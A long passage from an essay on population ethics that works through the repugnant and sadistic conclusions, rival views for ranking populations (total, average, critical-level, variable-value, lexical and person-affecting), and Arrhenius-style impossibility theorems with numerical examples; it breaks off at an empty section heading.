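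Smith's best example is death. He asks whether being dead counts as zero utility or as minus infinity, since many people would do anything to avoid it. Suppose a gamble has a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of utopia, and the world as it is scores 100. If extinction scores zero, we should take the gamble as long as utopia scores more than about 111. If extinction scores minus infinity, we should refuse, however good utopia is and however small the risk. Minus infinity can't be right, since people accept small risks of death every day. But zero makes the gamble look alarmingly easy to justify, and the only basis total utilitarianism gives for a value in between is the welfare that extinction would prevent.

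### Judging extreme cases

Hendrycks's critics raise the general question of whether, when nearly everyone finds a theory's conclusion horrible, something is wrong with the theory or with us.

If the deceived businessman's life really was worse for him than the life of the man whose family loved him, then pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well, however many other cases hedonism gets right. The hedonist therefore has to deny that it was worse, and she can do so more persuasively if she can explain why people would judge it worse even if it wasn't.

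One such explanation is *status quo bias*, a preference for how things already are. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing Nozick's question by imagining that you learn you have been in the machine all along. Would you leave your family and career, which are illusions, for a real life you know nothing about? Psychologists have since put such questions to people. If you would stay where you are in both versions, you may be attached to your own life rather than to reality. This possibility considerably weakens the original experience machine argument. But status quo bias can't explain our judgement about the businessman, since nobody in that case is changing anything, or the preference for Haydn, since a soul in heaven has no status quo.

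Another explanation is that we can't grasp large numbers. Someone who feels the same about an oyster life of 400 years and one of 400 million years isn't responding to how much pleasure there is. A hedonist agrees that Haydn's life is better than 400 years as an oyster, so perhaps our feeling is correct at that length and fails to change as the oyster's life gets longer. The series of lives between Haydn and the oyster supports this explanation, because it replaces one judgement about an unimaginable length with many judgements about small changes. The explanation is less convincing for hedonium, where critics object to what is missing rather than to the amount of pleasure, so a better sense of scale wouldn't answer them.

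Some utilitarians reply to all such cases at once. *Utilitarianism and its discontents* (2017) describes our moral intuitions as a hodge-podge that evolved because each was useful for cooperation, and says it is doubtful that any ethical theory can avoid violating at least one that we cherish. If so, finding a horrible implication of utilitarianism isn't enough to reject it, and we also have to look at the implications of its rivals, as Hendrycks's critics did with the family dog.

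In *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, Bentham's Bulldog compares people who reject utilitarianism for its strange results to people who reject economics because they dislike what demand curves imply about rent control. The comparison is only partly fair, because economists can check how a rent cap affected the supply of flats, but there is no similar way to check whether the oyster's life was better than Haydn's. In ethics, intuitions are a large part of the evidence, and utilitarians rely on them too when they say that suffering is bad whoever suffers it.

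Evolution also explains why we think pleasure is good, since animals that enjoyed eating were more likely to eat. A hedonist who distrusts our other intuitions because of their evolutionary origin therefore has to say why she trusts this one. She might answer that whenever we feel pleasure, we notice directly that it is good, rather than inferring this from an intuition. Even if she is right, this shows only that pleasure is good, not that it is the only good.

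## The repugnant conclusion and the attempts to avoid it

In Crisp's example, the oyster's life eventually contains more pleasure than Haydn's because tiny amounts of pleasure add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit showed that adding up welfare across lives leads to a similar result, which he called the *repugnant conclusion*: for any population of ten billion or more people, all with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living.

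Total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion by simple arithmetic. Let A be a population of 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Let Z be a population in which everyone has a welfare of 0.01. If Z has 100 trillion members, its total is also 1 trillion, and if it has more, total utilitarianism ranks it above A. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares a population like Z to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain a single drop. The heap may contain more milk than a crate of full bottles.

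The same arithmetic works for any kind of welfare. Suppose a person's welfare is the sum of the pleasure, knowledge and friendship in her life. Someone in Z might have 0.004 units of pleasure, 0.003 of knowledge and 0.003 of friendship, and 100 trillion people like her would still match A. A desire theorist gets the same result from people whose satisfied desires barely outweigh their frustrated ones. In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) regard the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, not just total utilitarianism. Someone who also values justice and beauty still has to rank A and Z when they are equally just and beautiful.

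### What life in Z is like

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) takes zero welfare to be the level at which it makes no difference whether a person continues to exist. A life with a welfare of 0.01 is just above that level, but very different lives could have this welfare, and some make the repugnant conclusion much harder to accept than others.

Parfit describes three versions of Z. In *Short-Lived Z*, people live only as long as some flowers bloom, though they may be ecstatic while they live. In *Roller-Coaster Z*, people have all the good things that people in A have, and almost as much that is bad. In *Drab Z*, lives contain nothing bad and hardly anything good. Parfit had earlier suggested that the only good things in Drab Z might be muzak and potatoes. He later decided that human lives in such conditions wouldn't be barely good, because some people would compose long poems in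 their heads and others would find life worse than nothing. He therefore asks us to imagine much simpler creatures, with pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun.

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests instead that privileged people in rich countries typically have lives barely worth living. If he is right, people in Z are about as well off as most readers of philosophy, and it is much easier to believe that Z, if large enough, would be better than A. But he seems to underestimate how good these readers' lives are, since few of them would be almost indifferent between continuing to live and dying now.

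We can also make Z sound worse than it is. Huemer points out that we may easily mistake a life at −1 for a life at 2, since we have to weigh many different good and bad things. Someone horrified by Z may be picturing lives that are bad for the people living them. She is right to be horrified by such lives, but Z doesn't contain them. Parfit's lizards are the fairest test, because their lives contain nothing bad and nobody could confuse those lives with ours.

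### The mere addition argument

We could avoid all this by rejecting total utilitarianism, if that were the only way to reach Z. But Parfit also had an argument that does not assume it. Start with A, which is 10 billion people at 100, and compare it with two other populations:

- **A+** has the same 10 billion people at 100, and another 10 billion at 40.
- **B** has the same 20 billion people as A+, all at 75.

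A+ seems no worse than A, because the original people lose nothing and the extra people have lives well worth living. B seems better than A+, because the total rises from 1.4 trillion to 1.5 trillion, the average rises from 70 to 75, and the inequality disappears. So B seems better than A.

We can then repeat the argument with B in place of A. Each round doubles the population by adding people at 40 percent of the current welfare level, and then puts everyone at 75 percent of that level. After 32 rounds, there are about 43 billion billion people with a welfare of about 0.01 each. If every round is an improvement, this population is better than A.

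The argument has a gap because "no worse" does not mean "at least as good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the argument works only if all populations are comparable. If A and A+ are incomparable, B can be better than A+ without being better than A, just as the better-paid legal job was better than the other legal job but not better than the clarinet.

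Huemer closes this gap by making the original people better off too. In his version, A is 1 million people at 100. A+ is the same people at 101, together with 99 million others at 1. Z is those same 100 million people, all at 3. He then needs only three principles:

- **Benign addition:** it is better if everyone who already exists gains and some extra people have worthwhile lives.
- **Non-anti-egalitarianism:** of two outcomes with the same people, one with a higher total, a higher average and more equality is better.
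- **Transitivity:** if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

A+ is better than A by benign addition. Z is better than A+ by non-anti-egalitarianism, since the total rises from 200 million to 300 million and everyone becomes equally well off. By transitivity, Z is better than A. Adding more people at lower levels lets us make Z's members as badly off as we like, so long as their lives stay worth living.

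The argument from benign addition is stronger than the original. A person who thinks that extra happy people don't make the world better can still accept benign addition, because the people who already exist also gain. Anyone who rejects the repugnant conclusion must therefore reject one of three principles that nearly everyone finds obvious.

### Averages

Three rival views still give each population one number, but use different formulas. In the table, *n* is the number of people and *w* is their average welfare. A is 10 billion people with average welfare of 100, and Z is now 200 trillion people with average welfare of 0.01, so Z has the higher total.

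| View | Formula | A | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *n* × *w* | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | *w* | 100 | 0.01 |
| Critical-level, set at 10 | *n* × (*w* − 10) | 900 billion | −1,998 trillion |
| Variable-value | *w* × 10 billion × *n* / (*n* + 10 billion) | 500 billion | 100 million |

The average view makes the value of a new life depend on how well off everyone else is. Suppose 10 billion people have a welfare level of 100. Adding 1 billion people at 50, who are all glad to be alive, lowers the average to about 95.5. Adding 100 million people at −100, who live in misery, lowers it only to about 98.0, so the average view implies that adding the miserable people is better.

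Gustaf Arrhenius calls the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding a larger number of people with good lives the *sadistic conclusion*. The average view has a similar problem when everyone is already miserable. If everyone has a welfare of −100, creating more people at −90 raises the average, although the new people would be better off never having been born.

Parfit objected that under average utilitarianism, whether we should have children depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they count towards the average too. If they had very good lives, a modern child with a good life may bring the average down.

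Huemer shows that ranking populations mostly by their total happiness, while giving the average a little weight, still leads to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose we can add either one person whose life is very slightly bad or a vast number of people whose faint happiness adds up to almost nothing. The total is nearly the same either way, but adding the vast number of people lowers the average almost to zero. However little weight the average gets, we can choose the numbers so that adding the bad life comes out better.

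### Critical levels

On a critical-level view, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level, which is 10 in the table. This avoids the repugnant conclusion but not a milder version, because a little over 90 trillion people with welfare of 10.01 would still outrank A. The milder version is easier to accept if, as Broome supposes, lives at the critical level are reasonably good.

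Lives between 0 and 10 are good for the people who live them, but the formula subtracts points for each one. For example, 10 billion people in torment at −100 score −1.1 trillion, while 200 billion people at 3 score −1.4 trillion. So the critical-level view ranks a world of mildly happy people below a world of torment. Huemer finds this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, and he seems right. Parfit thinks it unfair to call the view sadistic, since its supporters would regret the mildly happy lives and take no pleasure in anyone's torment, but he can't see how the view could be true.

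A supporter could instead count lives between 0 and 10 as neither good nor bad for the world. A world where a billion people live at 1 would then be no worse than one where they live at 9. Parfit suggests calling this the *callous conclusion*.

### Lives that count for less and less

On a variable-value view, a life at a given level of welfare adds less value to the world the more people there are. The total value of lives at that level then has a ceiling, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng described views that work like total utilitarianism for small populations and like the average view for large ones, though Ng prefers the total view.

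Because these views approach the average view, they also imply the sadistic conclusion once enough people exist. Suppose 1 trillion people already exist at 100. The formula in the table gives them a score of about 990 billion. Adding 100 billion people at 50 lowers the score to about 946 billion, while adding 10 billion people at −100 lowers it only to about 971 billion. The ancient Egyptians matter here too, since the value of a new child depends on how many people have already lived.

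Ted Sider devised a variable-value view without this problem. The best-off person's welfare counts in full, and each next person's counts for less. But suppose each person's welfare counts half as much as that of the person before. Two people at 10 and 1 then score 10.5, while two people at 6 each score 9, although the second pair has more total welfare and shares it equally. Sider apparently rejected his own view for this reason.

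It is also unclear why good lives should count for less when there are more of them. Huemer observes that a thirteenth trip to Paris is usually worth less than the first because the traveller gets less out of it, but the ten-billionth happy person gets as much out of her life as the first did.

Parfit adds that suffering plainly doesn't matter less just because there is already a lot of it. But if bad lives keep their full weight while each additional good life counts for less, the results are strange. Suppose we create a million people at 10 and one person at −10, which seems fine, and then keep doing so. The goodness of the happy lives approaches its ceiling, while the badness of the unhappy lives keeps growing. Eventually the whole population becomes bad, although 999,999 in every million of its members are glad to be alive.

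### Excellent lives first

Lexical views give excellent lives absolute priority over lesser ones. A simple version ranks populations by the number of people with welfare above 50, and uses total welfare only to break ties. A then ranks above Z however many people Z contains. But one person at 51 also ranks above a trillion people at 49, although she is hardly better off than any of them. The same sharp break made it hard to give Haydn's pleasures lexical priority over the oyster's.

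In 1986 Parfit proposed that losing one of the best things in life is a change for the worse, however much everyone gains in other ways. He suggested that the loss of Mozart's music might be one such change, even if we still had Haydn's. Huemer replies that Mozart is only slightly better than Haydn, so it is hard to see why no other gain could make up for the loss. The proposal, which Parfit himself sometimes found crazy, also implies that letting a few people hear Mozart might matter more than food and medical care for millions.

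By 2016, Parfit thought he could avoid the repugnant conclusion without a sharp break. He considers a series of populations from A to Z, each much larger than the last and slightly worse off per person, and denies that each is better than the one before. He thinks neighbours in the series are "imprecisely equally good", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, like the law and the clarinet. This relation isn't transitive, since both legal jobs were imprecisely as good as the clarinet and yet one legal job was better than the other. In the same way, A can be better than Z even though no single step in the series is a dramatic loss.

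He also has to answer arguments like Huemer's, in which the original people gain welfare before everyone shares it. If sharing lowers the best lives from 200 to 2, he can point to what disappears with them, such as art, science and deep friendship. He thinks this loss can make the more equal world worse even though its people have more welfare in total, which is a reasonable view for a pluralist.

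But Parfit admits that his view is less plausible when the steps are small. In A, *N* people are at 100. In a second population, which he calls Raised A Plus, the *N* people are at 101 and a million times as many others are at 95. In a third, all of these people are at 99. He agrees that Raised A Plus is better than A, so to avoid reaching Z he must deny that moving everyone to 99 is an improvement. This move takes 2 units from about one person in a million and gives 4 units to everyone else. Parfit concedes that the denial is implausible in itself, but he finds it less implausible than the repugnant conclusion. His defence therefore works only for people who already find the conclusion very repugnant.

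Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* combines a lexical view with the total view. On this theory, a greater sum of welfare is always better, but the repugnant conclusion does not follow. The calculation with 100 trillion people assumed that a welfare of 0.01 is a definite fraction of a welfare of 100, so that enough lives at 0.01 must eventually add up to more than a life at 100. If no number of mediocre lives contains as much welfare as a population of excellent ones, A has the higher total. We then can't measure welfare with ordinary real numbers, and we still have to say where the mediocre lives begin.

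### Better for whom?

Jan Narveson defended a *person-affecting* view, on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Z is worse than A for everyone who exists in both. Narveson denies that Z is better for the extra people in it, because they don't exist in A and so have no welfare there. If he is right, Z is better for nobody, and so on this view it is not better than A.

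Huemer asks us to imagine that we could make everyone alive slightly happier by creating ten billion people who would live in constant agony. By Narveson's reasoning, this would be an improvement, because it is better for the rest of us and not worse for the ten billion, who would otherwise have had no welfare level. Narveson's defenders could add that misery counts against creating a person while happiness doesn't count in favour. Many people believe this, but it is hard to explain why we should treat the two so differently.

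A person-affecting view doesn't reliably favour A either. If nobody exists in both A and Z, neither population is better for anyone, and the view gives us no reason to prefer the 10 billion excellent lives in A.

In Huemer's version of the mere addition argument, a person-affecting view also produces a circular ranking. A+ is better than A for the original million people. Z seems better than A+, since both contain the same 100 million people and Z has more welfare, shared equally. But A is better than Z, because Z is worse for the original million and the other 99 million don't count.

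### Going round in circles

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels accept that "better than" can go in a circle like this. Temkin argues that what matters in a comparison can depend on which outcomes we are comparing. When we compare A+ with Z, for example, we care about equality among people who exist either way, but this consideration doesn't arise when we compare A with Z. If he is right, we can accept every step of the mere addition argument and still reject its conclusion.

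No utility function can represent a circular ranking, and a person who ranks outcomes this way may also lose money. She might pay a little each time to swap A for A+, A+ for Z, and then Z for A, which she had at the start. Rachels and others reply that it may not always be rational to choose the better of two options, so she need not make all of these trades.

Huemer also has an argument against circular rankings that doesn't depend on anyone's choices. In a simple version, three planets that have no contact with each other contain A, Z and A+, in that order, and a reshuffle leaves them with Z, A+ and A. If the ranking is circular, every planet now has a worse population than before. But the universe contains the same three populations, so it can't have become worse. Temkin could reply that we can't judge the universe one planet at a time, but it is much easier to believe that the universe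 gets worse if every isolated part of it does than to be sure that Z is worse than A.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks we should accept the repugnant conclusion because every way of avoiding it is worse. Theorems by Arrhenius and others support the claim that every way of avoiding it has a serious drawback. The remaining reason to reject the conclusion is the intuition that Z is worse than A, which Huemer gives several reasons to distrust.

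When we picture the two populations, we may be asking which one we would like to belong to, which ignores how many people get to live at all. We are also bad at seeing how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Parfit replies that even if we can't imagine billions of lives, we understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than A. We do understand it, but we could still be wrong to believe it.

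Tännsjö proposes a fairer way to consult our preferences than asking whether we would rather live in A or Z. In Huemer's example, A has 1 million people at welfare level 100 and Z has 100 million at level 3. We can instead ask whether we would prefer a certain life at 3, which represents Z, or a gamble with a 1 in 100 chance of a life at 100 and otherwise no further life, which represents A. The gamble has an expected welfare of only 1. Choosing Z is not absurd when the question is framed this way, though many people might still take the gamble, and the comparison depends on counting non-existence as zero.

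Huemer also argues for the conclusion directly, by trading the intensity of a benefit for its duration, and then for the number of people who receive it. Suppose Sue watches a music video while eating a cucumber sandwich, and each gives her a welfare of 10 for five minutes, so together they give her 20. Watching the video first and eating the sandwich afterwards would be just as good, and would give her 10 for ten minutes. Huemer thinks it would also be just as good if Sue had the video and a new person, Mary, came into existence and had the sandwich. So we can halve the level of welfare and double the number of people as often as we like without making anything worse. The argument's weakness is its assumption that benefits add up within a life, which someone who prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's will not grant.

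Another of Huemer's arguments is about Jon and Mary, who have two children and are considering a third. The child would have a good life but would be a slight burden on her parents. A friend advises them that it would be better not to have her. They have a daughter anyway, Sally, and everything turns out as expected. Twenty years later, the friend remarks that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the remark outrageous, although the two judgements must be true or false together. Huemer trusts our reaction to the remark because it is easier to sympathise with Sally once she exists. Good manners may explain some of the difference, but the example suggests that we undervalue people who don't exist yet.

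Even someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion need not try to bring about a world like Z. Suppose, for illustration, that average welfare is 100 on a nearly empty planet and falls by 5 with each additional billion people. Total welfare is then highest at 10 billion people, with an average welfare of 50. At 19.9 billion people, average welfare is 0.5 and the total is about a fiftieth of that maximum. In practice, then, total utilitarians have strong reasons to oppose human overcrowding and poverty, but this argument does not remove the worry about utility monsters.

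### The statement of 2021

Twenty-nine researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, published a joint statement in 2021 that the repugnant conclusion gets too much attention. Tännsjö, Ng, Broome and Greaves were among them. They wrote in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) that avoiding the conclusion "should no longer be the central goal driving population ethics research". Two of the signatories, Spears and Budolfson (2021), wrote in *Repugnant conclusions* that the field had long concentrated on avoiding the conclusion and was therefore far from being able to guide policies, such as education subsidies, that affect how many people will exist.

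The signatories agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other features matter and may be decisive. They also agreed that the conclusion gives us no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, even though many plausible principles lead to it. They did not endorse the conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy, and they left open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

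Their reasons differed, and some rejected reasons that others gave. Some distrust our intuitions about huge numbers, as Huemer does. Some say that theories that imply the conclusion may still give sensible results for every population we could actually bring about. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before we have settled how to rank populations, in which case the conclusion may not be well defined. The statement is therefore good evidence that many experts no longer treat the conclusion as a decisive objection, but it doesn't show which of their reasons is right.

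Zuber and colleagues also point out that Parfit changed his mind about method late in his career. In a 2017 paper, he called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that we can't reject a strong argument merely by calling its conclusion implausible. This change makes his reply about Raised A Plus look weaker, since that reply rejects a plausible premise mainly because of the conclusion it leads to. The change doesn't mean that he came to accept the repugnant conclusion.

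Critics mostly objected to the form of the statement. One agreed with every claim in it but thought philosophers should persuade each other with arguments, not lists of names. Another saw a hint of social pressure, and a third wanted to know what population ethicists should work on instead. Critics also noted that nobody had surveyed the field, so thirty equally eminent people might have been willing to sign an opposing statement. Defenders replied that the arguments against relying on this intuition had been in print for years and most of the field had ignored them, so it made sense to repeat them where people would notice. This is a fair defence of publishing the statement, though the critics were right that it contained few new arguments.

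A more fundamental objection to the debate is that there may be nothing to add up. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that utility is a theoretical construct for comparing ways to distribute a community's resources, not a quantity in people's heads. If so, the calculation with 100 trillion people doesn't make sense. But the mere addition argument is harder to dismiss, because it relies on judging whether one distribution is better than another, which is what utility is for on John Q's account.

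## Impossibility theorems for ranking populations

Gustaf Arrhenius, who named the sadistic conclusion, has proved a series of theorems about ranking populations. Each takes a few conditions that seem hard to deny and shows that no ranking satisfies them all. Total utilitarians reach the repugnant conclusion by adding up welfare, but the theorems also cover rankings that don't add anything, so there is little hope of avoiding that conclusion just by giving up addition.

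### Four conditions that conflict

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of these theorems. It has four conditions, which apply when other things, such as freedom and beauty, are equal:

- **Quality:** there is at least one population, whose members all have the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
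- **Inequality aversion:** take any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest. There is some larger number of people at the lowest level such that it would be at least as good to put both groups at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if everyone in one population has the same welfare, and everyone in another population of the same size has less, the first is better.
- **Dominance addition:** adding people with positive welfare, while making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.

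Suppose 10 people at 100 are a population of the kind that the quality condition requires. We can then change it in three steps:

1. Raise the 10 people to 101 and add 1,000 people at 1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good.
2. Put all 1,010 people at 2. By inequality aversion, the result is again at least as good. (If 1,000 people at the bottom are too few for this, we can add more in the first step, since dominance addition sets no limit.)
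3. Raise everyone to 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

By transitivity, 1,010 people at 3 are better than 10 people at 100. But 3 is a very low level of welfare, so the quality condition implies that the 10 people are at least as good, which contradicts the first ranking. The third step is needed because the first two alone would allow the populations to be equally good, which the quality condition permits.

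The argument resembles Huemer's, but inequality aversion, unlike his egalitarian principle, is defined without reference to totals or averages. It is also a very weak condition, which mainly rules out giving the best-off people absolute priority. Arrhenius (2021) points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that someone can accept it and still think that a hundred people must rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10.

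Since nobody can satisfy all four conditions, each of the familiar views must break at least one.

| View | Condition it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Quality | Enough people at 3 outrank any population at 100 |
| Average | Dominance addition | Step 1 lowers the average from 100 to about 2 |
| Critical-level, set at 10 | Dominance addition | Step 1 lowers the score from 900 to −8,090 |
| Most lives above 50, then highest total | Inequality aversion | Step 2 leaves nobody above 50 |
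| Highest welfare for the worst-off person | Dominance addition | Step 1 lowers the worst-off from 100 to 1 |

The last of these views involves no adding, so summing can't be the only source of the problem. Arrhenius states dominance addition more strongly, so that the first step is a definite improvement, and the contradiction then follows for any transitive ranking, even an incomplete one that leaves some pairs of populations unranked.

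The easiest condition to reject is probably dominance addition. An egalitarian may think that adding a thousand people at 1 makes a world where everyone was at 100 worse. Arrhenius replies that the gains to the original people count in favour of the change. But someone who thinks the thousand extra lives do serious harm is unlikely to think that a gain of one unit for each of the ten original people outweighs it.

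### Stronger theorems

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000), he does without dominance addition. He shows that any ranking based on welfare that satisfies three reasonable conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. Eckersley puts the theorem as a choice between six evils. Every complete ranking of populations implies at least one of these:

- the repugnant conclusion;
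- the sadistic conclusion;
- that for any population of equally happy people, there is a better one of the same size with a lower total, a lower average and more inequality;
- that one population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier;
- that it can be bad to add a group of people, but better to add a larger and worse-off group;
- that creating excellent lives, however many, can't make up for one person's welfare falling from just above zero to just below it.

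Huemer and Tännsjö would choose the first. Arrhenius makes this choice less comfortable in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) with what he calls the *very repugnant conclusion*. This is the claim that, for any population with excellent lives and any number of people in torment, a population made up of the tormented people and enough people with lives barely worth living would be better than the excellent one. Total utilitarianism implies this too. 10 billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of 1 trillion, while 10 billion people at −100 and 300 trillion at 0.01 have a total of 2 trillion. Unlike Parfit's lizards, who had nothing bad in their lives, this larger population includes 10 billion people in agony.

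The 2011 theorem combines egalitarian dominance with four other conditions. The first, roughly, is that we avoid the very repugnant conclusion, whoever else exists. The second is that a slight loss to one of the best-off people can be outweighed if enough of the worst-off gain at least as much. The third is that a slight loss to one person can be outweighed if enough others have excellent lives instead of barely good ones. The fourth, *weak non-sadism*, is that there is some number of terrible lives that it is never better to add than any number of good lives. A critical-level view breaks weak non-sadism because, however many people in torment we could add, it would be worse to add enough mildly happy people at welfare level 3.

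Arrhenius's proof doesn't require welfare to be numerical, or even every two lives to be comparable. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem with the theorem. The theorem does assume that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps, for example by shortening a life by a minute or adding a minor pain. Without this assumption, some rankings satisfy all five conditions. They treat certain differences in welfare as infinitely greater than others, much as Nebel's theory does.

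Pain seems to spoil goods such as friendship and understanding gradually. Pain that is almost bad enough to stop someone enjoying a friend's company will already have spoiled most of the enjoyment. This counts against defending such a ranking by saying that pain destroys these goods once it becomes intense enough, so that one more pinprick can cause a loss of a different order.

Rejecting the idea that we must bring about the best outcome may not avoid the problem either. Cato, Harada and Oshitani offer two impossibility results meant to show that deontologists, who deny that we always ought to produce the most welfare, face a version of it too.

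### People whom our choices do not affect

So far, each population has contained everyone who ever lives. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, since nothing we do now can change the lives of the dead. Spears and Budolfson observe that economists' usual definition of the repugnant conclusion leaves these people out. They propose a broader definition, on which a view is repugnant if it implies that, for at least one unaffected population, adding a vast number of barely good lives would be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones.

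The average view looks much worse on this definition. Suppose ten people already exist at −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. Adding the ten raises the average to −0.5, while adding the 10,000 raises it to about −0.01, so the average view favours the 10,000 lives that are barely worth living. Total utilitarianism favours the ten excellent lives, which add 90 units instead of a hundredth of a unit.

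Spears and Budolfson prove that this is part of a general pattern. Their main theorem covers rankings that are complete and transitive, treat everyone alike, and make any small group matter less and less as the rest of the population grows. If such a ranking also meets a modest condition, for example that a population of equally happy people is always better than one of equally miserable people, it implies the very repugnant conclusion for some unaffected population. The theorem applies to the total, average and variable-value views and to many versions of the priority view.

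A few views escape, including critical-level views and *maximin*, which ranks populations by their worst-off member. To include these, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again, so that the tiny benefits may go to people who exist anyway. Suppose someone has a welfare of −200 whatever we do. We can create a million people at 100, or create a million at −100 and raise that person's welfare by a hundredth of a unit. Maximin ranks the second option higher because the worst-off person is very slightly better off.

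Spears and Budolfson conclude that repugnance can't help us choose between theories, because every plausible theory has some repugnant implications. Their conclusion depends on whether the new cases are as bad as the original Repugnant Conclusion. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, replies that the version with unaffected people isn't necessarily counterintuitive. Spears and Budolfson seem to be right about this. If 10 billion excellent lives are better than a vast drab population, it is hard to see why the existence of aliens in a galaxy nobody can reach should change that.

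But a view meets their definition if it ranks the drab lives first given *some* unaffected population, and views differ in how many unaffected populations lead to that ranking. Total utilitarianism ranks the drab lives first whoever else exists, while the average view does so only if the unaffected people are, on average, worse off than the drab ones. Someone could reasonably prefer a theory that goes wrong in fewer cases, so we need to know what the unaffected population is actually like.

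### Averages in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that as the unaffected population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view. Suppose *N* people with average welfare *c* exist whatever we do, and we add *n* people whose welfare totals *T*. The new average is

*c* + (*T* − *nc*) / (*N* + *n*).

If *N* is very large, the divisor is almost the same whichever group we add, so the best group is the one with the highest *T* − *nc*. This is the critical-level formula with a critical level of *c*.

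They give the example of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create many more people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours the first option however many people we could create. With 100 billion new people, the average would be about 1.45 instead of 2. But suppose a trillion other creatures have already lived, with an average welfare of zero. Raising the 10 billion then gives an average of about 0.02, while creating the 100 billion gives about 0.14, so the average view now favours the larger population, as the total view does.

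The unaffected population may well be this large. According to an earlier version of the paper (Tarsney and Thomas 2020), the Earth has in recent history held billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time. If these animals count, and their lives are close to neutral on average, the average view will agree with the total view about most practical questions, including how much it matters that humanity survives. If their average welfare is below zero, the critical level is also negative, so creating slightly miserable people counts as an improvement.

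Variable-value views come to resemble critical-level views in the same way, and several egalitarian views come to resemble the priority view. One view gives each person less weight the better off she is relative to others. In a large world, this view implies that a tiny benefit to one person can outweigh an astronomical benefit to someone slightly better off.

These results hold in the limit of a large unaffected population, and how large it must be depends on the populations being compared. A defender of the average view can also average only over future people, which Tarsney and Thomas admit is a challenge for their argument. Still, the average view is much harder to recommend as a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion if its verdicts depend on how happy past insects were.

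### A formula that avoids both conclusions

Sakamoto, an economist at Tokyo University of Science, has found a complete ranking that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. It also satisfies four standard axioms: it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare; a population is better if someone gains and nobody loses; moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes a population worse; and the ranking has no sudden jumps among populations of the same size.

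The score has two parts. The first rises with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. For this part, the table uses the arctangent of total welfare, whose ceiling is about 1.57. The second part is the *geometric mean* of people's welfare levels, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* levels. It counts as zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

| Population | First part | Geometric mean | Score |
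|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1.57 | 100 | 101.57 |
| Any number of people at 3 | At most 1.57 | 3 | At most 4.57 |
| 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 | 1.57 | 1.05 | 2.62 |
| A trillion people at 100 | 1.57 | 100 | 101.57 |
| A trillion people at 100 and one at 0 | 1.57 | 0 | 1.57 |
| One person at 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.79 |

No number of people at 3 can outrank the 10 people at 100, so the formula avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because adding people with bad lives lowers the first part and reduces the second to zero, while adding people with good lives does neither.

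The formula violates a condition that Sakamoto calls *monotonicity for the addition of zero well-being*. The condition requires that we can always make up for adding one person at zero to a happy population by making everyone else sufficiently better off. Under the formula we can't, because the geometric mean is zero however much the others gain. Sakamoto calls the trillion happy people a "galactic utopia" and admits that a single person at zero would ruin it. With the numbers in the table, the utopia with that person added ranks below a population of one person at 1.

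Restoring the missing condition brings back the repugnant conclusion. Sakamoto proves that, on any ranking that has no jumps and avoids the sadistic conclusion, once one person is at zero, adding more people at zero makes no difference. So we can add one person at zero, compensate by raising everyone else, and then add a billion more people at zero without making the population worse. Sharing the welfare equally then leaves everyone just above zero, in a population at least as good as the one we started with. This proof doesn't need a complete ranking either.

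The formula breaks dominance addition, as the third row shows, so it is not a counterexample to Arrhenius's result. The "standard axioms" in Sakamoto's title include no condition about when adding people is acceptable. Sakamoto calls the escape superficial and offers another ranking that keeps monotonicity but allows jumps. On that ranking, one slightly bad life makes any happy world worse, however much everyone else gains.

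Bossert, Cato and Kamaga studied a broad class of variable-value views and found that, given a mild condition about limits, any view in the class that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion.

### Leaving comparisons open

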